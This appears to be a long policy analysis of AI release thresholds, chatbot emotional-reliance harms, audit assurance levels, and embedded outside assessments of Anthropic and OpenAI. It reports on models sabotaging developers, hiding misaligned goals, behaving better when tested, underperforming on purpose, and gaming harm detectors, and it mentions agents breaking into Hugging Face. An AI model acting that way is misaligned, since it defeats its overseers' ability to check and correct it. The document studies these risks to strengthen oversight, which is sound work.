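The best-documented candidate for a chronic harm is the effect of relying heavily on chatbots for emotional support. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the worrying form of emotional reliance as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It also estimates how often signs of this attachment and of two kinds of crisis appear. The head counts for 800 million weekly users come from Platformer, a technology newsletter.

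| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

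The last column assumes that the rates have not changed since October 2025, which nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raised the reported number of weekly users to 900 million in February, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put it above one billion in September. OpenAI does not appear to have published new prevalence rates with either figure.

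These are counts of people who show signs of trouble, many of whom would be in trouble even without ChatGPT. The three groups overlap. The estimates are also fragile, because false alarms can outnumber real cases when the condition being detected is rare. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 16 people in every 10,000, of whom 10 would be false alarms. Unless the company corrected for this, it would report more than twice the true rate. OpenAI warns of this problem and says its estimates may change materially.

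OpenAI has better data on how its models reply. It estimated that an October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies on emotional reliance by about 80 per cent in real use. Clinicians reviewed 507 difficult conversations and found 42 per cent fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across the different kinds of sensitive conversation, so what counts as an undesired answer is somewhat unclear. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models and published baseline results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company therefore now tests for a slow harm before release, but it didn't announce a result that would stop a release.

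OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards can fall short. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI has since reported that newer models followed its policies in about 99 per cent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 per cent for an earlier model.

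Outside tests broadly support the claim of improvement. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that newer models respond much better when the crisis is obvious but still sometimes struggle with less clear cases, such as role-play or fiction about suicide. Digital Trends mentions a study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. But simulated users can't become lonelier or more dependent, so tests like Transluce's measure how models behave, not how they affect people.

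OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied actual users. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 recruits use the product daily for a month. Voice mode made no difference to people's outcomes, but those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

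This is suggestive but can't establish cause, because loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more. All 981 people used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group of similar people who didn't, and a month is short for a harm that might take years to develop. The study may be most useful for identifying whom to watch, since an average over all users would hide problems among the heaviest ones.

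Many people may be at risk. Stanford researchers found that 24 per cent of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health. Some presumably benefited, especially those who couldn't afford a therapist. Digital Trends, relaying a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, lists at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting in 2025 that followed extended ChatGPT conversations, but cautions that the association doesn't prove the chatbot caused any of them. OpenAI faced at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which it has retired.

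There is good evidence that many vulnerable people confide in chatbots, and decent evidence that recent models treat them better than earlier ones did. We still know little about how much chatbots leave anyone worse off.

### Thousands of injuries without an incident

An invented example shows how a severe total can arise from a tiny risk. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and causes one grave injury for every 10 million of them each week:

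1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 120 injuries a week

120 × 52 = 6,240 injuries a year

This product would reach OpenAI's figure for severe harm within a year and exceed the state laws' casualty figure every week. But the injured people would be strangers in different countries, each with a different last conversation before the injury, and investigators would find no single incident linking them.

Tests before release would almost certainly miss the problem. If the company gave the model to 100,000 volunteers for a week, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one injury.

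The example shows that severity, as OpenAI defines it, does not separate sudden harms from slow ones. The fifth criterion does, so it needs its own justification. The total doesn't prove that the company should withdraw the product, since almost anything that a billion people use contributes to some deaths. Each user's risk would be about 1 in 190,000 a year, which many people would accept for something useful, and the chatbot might prevent more injuries than it caused.

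### Do slow harms leave enough time?

A threshold can delay a valuable product for months on the basis of uncertain tests, which makes sense if the harm would be over before anyone could respond. With slow harms, a developer has time to watch for trouble, change the model and watch again, so ordinary safety work should be enough. Adding every social problem to the framework would also distract staff from the few urgent dangers.

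OpenAI's record somewhat supports this argument. The company had no threshold for emotional reliance, but it found a problem there, consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and reported far fewer bad replies within months.

The argument assumes that someone notices a slow harm while it is still small. In the invented example, suppose that injuries of the same kind happen anyway to 10 in every 100,000 people each year. Among 1.2 billion users that is 120,000 injuries, and the chatbot adds about 5 per cent. Changes in the economy or in how hospitals keep records could easily hide a rise of that size. By the formula used earlier for the laboratory trials, a company would need a year-long randomised trial of about 60 million people with the chatbot and 60 million without it to detect the rise.

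Research and redress have also been slower than the argument suggests. OpenAI and MIT ran their study in the autumn of 2024, about two years after ChatGPT came out, and according to the Times the company had never studied its users' emotional attachment before. The first prevalence figures came a year later. With social media, redress took longer still. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, Meta agreed only in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

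Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI, raises a more serious worry in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes decisive risks, which arrive as one overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse. If she is right, the slow phase gives little warning and the final phase leaves no time to respond. A defender of OpenAI's criterion can reply that no developer could measure the resilience of whole societies when deciding whether to release one model. That seems correct, but it doesn't apply to the narrower harms that a single product causes.

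A defender can also say that companies needn't wait for proof. OpenAI changed its models in response to warning signs, before any court or study had settled what caused the harm. But this helps only if the company looks for the signs and acts on them even when doing so is against its interests.

The developer also holds most of the data. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the gap in knowledge on large technology companies being deliberately opaque. Outside testers usually reach a model through its API, where it can behave differently than in the chatbot app most people use. Transluce could study that difference only because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access.

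OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026, illustrates the difficulty. The Indian Express reports that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is reassuring, but any harm probably falls on that small group. OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Nobody can tell whether the reminders work without knowing how many of those conversations would have ended that soon anyway.

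OpenAI published its 2025 prevalence figures voluntarily, even though they were bound to produce bad headlines. Companies have reasons to find problems before plaintiffs do, but lawsuits also give them reasons to measure less, since a published rate can become evidence against them. A company that publishes voluntarily can also stop whenever the numbers get worse.

Finally, having time to respond to a slow harm helps only if people can still reverse it when they find it. Updating a model can't restore a marriage that ended while a user was absorbed in a chatbot. Institutional harms may also be hard to reverse. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI systems replace human participation, that need shrinks, and people may lose the means to change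 course, even though each step could look reasonable to whoever takes it.

Their argument is speculative, and a release threshold at one company would do little to prevent the replacement they describe, which happens through the choices of thousands of employers and officials. Emotional reliance is much easier to manage because one company controls the product, can observe much of how people use it, and can change it.

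The case for exclusion therefore supports leaving slow harms out of the capability thresholds that companies test before release. It doesn't justify having no limit at all, because a company that says "we will notice and respond" is predicting its own behaviour, and companies adopted thresholds so that people wouldn't have to rely on such predictions.

### What a threshold monitored after release could look like

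To set a threshold for a slow harm, the developer would choose a rate to monitor, a comparison group, and an action to take if the rate gets too high. This would be closer to a risk threshold than a capability threshold, because it would limit harm observed in use.

A rise in the share of users who mention suicide could mean that the chatbot is hurting people, or that more people in distress have found it helpful. A better measure would follow the same users over time. For example, the company could count how many users who showed no sign of heightened attachment in their first month show it six months later. An article in *JAMA Network Open*, as summarised by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, proposes separating crisis conversations, requests for clinical help and broad emotional use. Only the third tier emphasises dependence, so a single rate for all three would mix different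 problems.

The company should choose the comparison group at random, for example by keeping a random share of users on the old model for a while after it launches a new one. Suppose 0.15 per cent of users on the old model show heightened attachment in a given week, and the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 0.18 per cent. It would need about 290,000 users in each group. If half of the detector's flags at the start were false alarms that the new model did not affect, detecting the same 20 per cent rise in real cases would take about 1.1 million users in each group. A company with a billion users would have enough for either test.

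Deciding how long a comparison should last is harder. Four weeks is too short to detect dependence that takes six months to develop, but keeping people on an old model for six months is hard to defend if the new one handles crises better. One way around this is to give everyone the same model and vary a feature, such as memory of past conversations or the frequency of break reminders.

The company would then publish its trigger before launch. It might promise to return users to the old model within two weeks if the new one raised the rate by a fifth or more. It would also need a fixed ceiling on the rate, since a series of releases could each raise it by a little less than the trigger.

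A fixed ceiling requires a stable method of measurement. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones because it keeps refining its definitions. It could run the old and new methods side by side for a few months after each change. Publishing a regular series of figures shouldn't be difficult, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) already tracks ChatGPT use over time with aggregated data.

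The monitored rate would need calibration too. Heightened attachment in chat logs matters only if it is correlated with worse wellbeing, which developers can't measure from the logs. Independent researchers could survey volunteers from both groups about their sleep, friendships and health. Severe injuries would still be too rare to measure this way, so the trigger would depend on milder, more common signs, just as biological tests depend on proxies for an attack.

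A company could also game the rate by training its model to steer conversations away from phrases that the detector recognises. Outside checks on the detector would make this harder, though how much harder depends partly on what auditors can see. A public trigger might also punish companies that measure carefully while their competitors measure nothing. Regulators could reduce that problem by requiring the same measurements for every chatbot with more than a certain number of users.

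OpenAI could start before a law requires it. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it already documents why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. A published rate of emotional reliance could be one of those conditions.

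## What an outside auditor must see to check a threshold claim

An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into verification, or confirming that a specific claim is true, and evaluation, or measuring the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its own release procedure is verifying a claim. To judge whether the procedure is good, the auditor also needs a standard to compare it with.

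People sometimes use the word "audit" for lighter checks, such as external evaluations. In an external evaluation, an outside body tests a model within a scope it has agreed with the developer, as Irregular did with Astra. The outside body reports what the model did, but it doesn't check the developer's own tests or how the developer used the results.

In a red-team exercise, people try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model or get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes a 2023 project in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours red-teaming a model that lacked the public version's safety tools. As with other demonstrations, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a team that fails may have missed an approach that would work.

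A reviewer of a finished report reads the company's argument, asks questions and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion, usually without repeating any tests. This kind of review can catch a bad inference from correct data, but a reviewer who never sees the data has to assume they are correct.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit's value depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost figures as very uncertain estimates.

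| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | What the audit can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Ability to query several versions of one system, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
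| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the insides of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff interviews | Sloppy work; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
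| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, surprise visits, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1 and concede that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure of both dates.

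AAL-2 differs from AAL-1 mainly in where the evidence comes from. An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers use.

An AAL-1 audit seems poorly suited to checking a claim that a model is below a threshold. Such claims are often wrong because testers didn't elicit the model's full capabilities, and AAL-1 can't detect capabilities that take skilled elicitation. Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That could be true even if the model would have succeeded with better tools or a longer attempt. An AAL-1 audit might be enough for a model that does badly on everything, but not for one near the threshold.

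Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would get more work if companies adopted the proposal. Its claims about feasibility and cost therefore deserve some caution. This incentive matters less for the lists of what each level can miss, because those lists make the authors' own line of work look weaker.

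### Checking that a model is below its threshold

Egret, the invented model from earlier, solved 74 of 100 laboratory tasks, short of the cut-off of 80. Suppose its developer announces that Egret is below the biological threshold, and an auditor checks the claim. The details below are also invented.

The auditor needs the threat model and the alternatives the company rejected. For example, an early draft might have included a trained biologist who uses Egret to save months of work, and the company might have dropped this scenario because it had no test for it. The tests would then fully match the final threat model, and an auditor who saw only that version would not know that the company had left out a plausible attacker.

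The auditor needs the company's reason for setting the cut-off at 80, and the messages and drafts from when it did so. These belong to the calibration record. If staff first proposed 70 and raised it after an early version of Egret scored 72, the auditor couldn't tell from the final number.

Raw transcripts show why the model failed. Suppose the test software crashed during 9 of Egret's 26 failed tasks. An auditor who saw only the score of 74 wouldn't know about the crashes. Leaving those tasks out gives 74 correct answers out of 91, or 81 per cent, which is above the cut-off. But long and difficult tasks may crash more often, so leaving them out could inflate the score, and the company should rerun them instead.

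The auditor also needs a list of every run, including those the company abandoned or didn't report. If Egret averages 81, with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the worst of ten runs will score about 75 on average. A company could report only that run without falsifying any data, and without the list the auditor couldn't tell that it had been selected.

Public documents are a weak substitute for transcripts. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological tests in developers' model cards. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found too little information about the other kinds of test to tell what their results meant.

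Testing a version of the model without refusals shows which of the failed tasks Egret is able to do. If Egret refused another 5 of the failed tasks, it solved 74 of the remaining 86, or 86 per cent. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away, so an auditor who tested only the public version could mistake refusals for lack of ability. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training for this reason. When it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report.

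Elicitation records show how hard the company tried to get the model's best performance. Outsiders can sometimes find a problem with elicitation from published information alone, as MCNAIR did with one of the tests behind Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 is below the CB-2 threshold. The test involved modelling and designing RNA sequences. People had two to three hours for it, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50 at the price of the related model Fable 5.1. MCNAIR put a comparable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Counting only pay and token prices, they would have had 6 to 15 times as much.

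MCNAIR couldn't tell whether a bigger budget would have raised the score, and asked Anthropic to publish results at several budgets. An auditor needs the full record to see whether the testers stopped while the model was still improving. Access to the model's internal workings could also help an auditor tell whether the model was underperforming on purpose, though methods for this are immature.

Contamination checks matter less for this claim than for most, because memorised answers raise the score towards the threshold. The auditor should worry more that a company has trained its model to do badly on material that resembles the test. Egret could then fail every question about one family of viruses and still be useful for work on another. If the model saw the test's jailbreaks in training, however, contamination can make its safeguards look better than they are.

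The most direct check is to search the training data. SecureBio's alternative takes less work: keep some tasks entirely private and compare the model's results on them with its results on tasks that others have seen. A large gap in either direction would be a warning, but the comparison wouldn't show what caused the gap or reveal training that affected both sets equally.

The auditor should also read the objections of staff who disagreed and interview some of them, because a disputed judgement can otherwise look unanimous. If two of Egret's testers wrote that the tasks were confusingly worded, the auditor could use their memo to decide which transcripts to read first, even though the memo wouldn't change the score.

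Companies rely on safeguards in case the claim is wrong, so the auditor also needs the results of attempts to defeat those safeguards and proof that they run wherever people use the model. For eleven months, the platforms of Anthropic's contractors had no biological blocking, and an outsider who tested only the company's public product during that time would probably have found nothing wrong.

An auditor can be right about a company's most visible system while readers wrongly take the finding to cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this error "portfolio blindness". A finding can also go out of date when the company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool. For both reasons, they want auditors to examine the organisation as well as the model.

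If a company will share only part of this material, the transcripts, the list of runs and the elicitation records are probably the most useful, because an auditor can use them to find the most common reasons a capable model gets a low score.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic made a claim of this type in its February 2026 Risk Report. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. Models had saturated most of the automated tests, so the claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

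For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress. METR received only summaries of the company's follow-up conversations with staff. It didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to keep this evidence out of the public report, and it didn't review the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

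The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49 per cent. METR pointed out that the answers therefore couldn't show that the risk was very low.

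Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. However, Anthropic didn't follow up in the same way with the other 11, so if any of them had given a reassuring answer because they misunderstood the question, the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

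METR also disputed the reasoning, arguing that AI might speed up progress dramatically without full automation if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, but didn't argue that it would happen before the automation of biology or cybersecurity. METR thought AI research probably would be automated first, but lacked the expertise to check.

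METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. METR's own tests helped persuade it, as did months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. An auditor working before release would have had a weaker case to assess, because there would have been no public use to consider.

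METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey, so it removed one significant and one minor objection from an updated version of the review. It published both versions in May and promised another if Anthropic's revised report differed in ways that mattered (METR, 2026). It also recommended that the survey have more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent.

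METR had already reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, where sabotage means actions the model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought some information in one passage could be public but otherwise largely accepted the redactions. The redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

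The private answers were more useful. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments. Anthropic's staff had done a basic manual check of those, which removed much of METR's concern. METR also learned that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

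METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It mainly objected that the model might behave better when it recognises a test, and that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model can do. METR remained unsure whether the model could hide misaligned goals. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions.

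An earlier pilot in 2025 had a bigger effect. According to Anthropic, METR and an internal team endorsed the company's risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments. Anthropic then substantially revised its threat models and changed its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

In all three cases, METR accepted the conclusion but criticised the support for it. Perhaps the risks were low and Anthropic argued for this badly. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of the automated research section, which might have led METR to accept the conclusion too readily. However, Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR's criticism was severe enough to make such leniency less likely.

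These reviews fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR saw more internal argument than an AAL-1 auditor might expect, but it relied on summaries, while an AAL-2 auditor would have interviewed employees.

### Reviewing the biological evidence

Checking the biological sections requires other specialists. MCNAIR cites SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a model for assessing chemical and biological risk. Under the arrangement MCNAIR takes from it, the assessor gets all the non-public data behind the company's determination, asks follow-up questions, and then publishes its own conclusions about the risk.

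MCNAIR wanted at least this much for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version to examine for risks such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological capabilities. The finding that the model was below CB-2 also depended heavily on expert opinion. MCNAIR thought fewer than ten experts may have been involved, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

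The public evidence indicates that MCNAIR agreed the model was probably below the threshold. Because there were so few experts, one dissenter could matter a lot, and an assessor with their notes could also find out whether they disagreed with one another and whether any of them thought the model was close to the threshold.

An auditor with complete access to the data a company used still can't see the results of tests the company never ran. An outside body that designs its own tests, as SecureBio does, can fill some of those gaps. But SecureBio also wrote the virology test that developers often use in their biological assessments. It would be judging its own work if it audited whether that test measures the right thing, so somebody else should probably check that.

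### How deep access should go

The Frontier Model Forum's advice leaves developers a lot of discretion over what they disclose about tests and safeguards, which fits a narrower role for outsiders. A developer that was equally cautious about what it showed auditors would bring them in for limited jobs, such as building a test that its own staff lack the expertise for, and would keep the rest of the evidence to itself.

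Leaving the testing and the decision to the company has some advantages. The company knows its model best, a bounded test is quick, and it is clear who is responsible for the decision. A badly designed audit could even do harm if a company got a certificate for passing a superficial check and people stopped asking questions.

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders limited to public information can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. They add that safety staff may face pressure to approve a model in time for its launch. METR's work supports the first point, because the public report did not indicate that one employee had never answered the survey's main question.

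METR found this by reading documents and asking questions, without needing the model's weights. The dispute over "deep" access combines access to the model with access to the company's records, and the two have different drawbacks. An auditor checking a threshold claim might find more errors by reading the records and questioning staff than by inspecting the weights, and the company would give away fewer secrets.

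A reviewer also needs independence, as well as access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the section on misalignment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code for this purpose. An AI reviewer can read far more than a small team of people and might find inconsistencies they would miss. But Mythos 5 is one of the models the section assesses, and if it were misaligned, its review would be least reliable on whether those models are misaligned.

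### Leaks, delay and hazardous information

Each additional person with access increases the risk that secrets will leak. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies. An auditor that works for several rivals might also unintentionally pass ideas between them.

Companies in other industries guard against leaks by having auditors work on the premises, giving them monitored computers, or dividing sensitive material among several people. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tested software that lets each side protect its secrets during an evaluation, though so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. These measures should be enough for most of what Egret's auditor needs. Drafts of a threat model and a list of test runs can stay in a locked room, and neither would let a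 thief run the AI model. Leaks are a much more serious worry at AAL-3, where auditors get full access to every model.

Delay is harder to avoid. METR published its review of the automated research section nine weeks after receiving Anthropic's supplementary evidence, and the review doesn't apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic made biological determinations for three new models between June and September 2026. If a months-long audit had to come before each release, either releases would slow down a lot or the audits would cover models the company had already replaced.

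Brundage and colleagues would schedule audit work by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for changes to the product. Each finding would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true. An auditor who already knew how a company elicits and records its results could check a new model much faster than one who didn't. Audits would still delay models near a threshold, but a few extra weeks are easiest to justify for those models.

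The best reason to restrict who sees biological transcripts is that a successful red-team session may contain advice an attacker could use. This is a weaker reason to exclude specialists who already have the knowledge. SecureBio writes dangerous questions itself and withholds the solutions to its private tests from developers. It also removes hazardous material from its public reports, but does not let developers remove results because they are unfavourable. Few organisations have both the expertise and the security to do this work, and reviewers who depend on the same few companies for access may be reluctant to upset them.

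A company sometimes has a good reason to refuse an auditor's request. When it doesn't, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, a rule they borrow from financial auditing. If Egret's developer withheld a version of the model without refusals and had no good reason, the auditor would report that the developer had not shown that Egret lacks the dangerous capability, rather than that the audit had found no evidence of it.

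## Who audits developers now, with what access and under which laws

Anthropic and OpenAI each brought outside assessors into the company in the autumn of 2026, although no law in force required it. Their chief executives had promised this in September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors.

Outsiders have mostly tested models before release, through external connections. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as tests of a model that confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. An embedded assessment gives outsiders something closer to an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that this access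 lets them examine risks that depend on how a company uses and controls its models internally.

### Four parts of independence

An auditor's independence depends on at least four things: who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope and who controls publication. Depending on which of these it controls, a company can avoid strict auditors, stop paying, keep the auditor away from its weakest evidence or withhold the findings. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects and not in others, so calling one "independent" without saying how is not very informative.

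Both companies chose their own assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This rules out one kind of conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators.

It is harder to establish how much developers pay their evaluators. METR has said in the past that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Losing a developer's goodwill would probably hurt METR less than it would hurt a small consultancy. Faculty, which works with Anthropic, is part of Accenture and sells its services. Goodfire, which works with OpenAI, is a private company that makes tools for examining the inside of a model. According to a report relayed by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire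 for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described on 15 October:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | Nobody named so far |
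| Third | Like an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

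Faculty's work is at an earlier stage. It covers model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. Faculty has more limited access and publication rights than METR. Anthropic is also talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which contains the company's most doubtful determination, that its models are below CB-2. SecureBio has the least access of the reviewers and needs permission to publish, which is the main weakness in the outside review of thresholds. The need for permission is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own rule that developers can't remove results because they are unfavourable. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after this review. Some extra caution about biology is reasonable, since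 an unredacted review could contain hazardous details, but the second tier already lets Anthropic redact those.

### OpenAI's four engagements

OpenAI signed its agreements a month later and announced them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company says assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

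Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims, which thezvi quotes:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the omission affects its conclusion.

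METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. They have agreed only the outline of a second assessment, which will cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. That work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems a fair description.

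| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope | Broad access to internal systems, with three subjects excluded | OpenAI and each assessor agree a task; METR sets priorities within one training run |
| Off limits | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; for Apollo, also whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
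| Control over publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI redacts confidential information; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Thresholds in scope | Yes, for AI research | No, only alignment and related safeguards |

GovAI's paper recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating serious findings. By that standard, both companies' engagements, of six weeks and four months, are pilots, and OpenAI calls its own a first phase.

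### Which assessors look at thresholds

METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Its review of the misalignment section came out on 20 October, and its review of the automated research section, which covers the AI research threshold, came out on 5 November. SecureBio is examining biology, so outsiders are reviewing Anthropic's determinations on at least two kinds of capability threshold.

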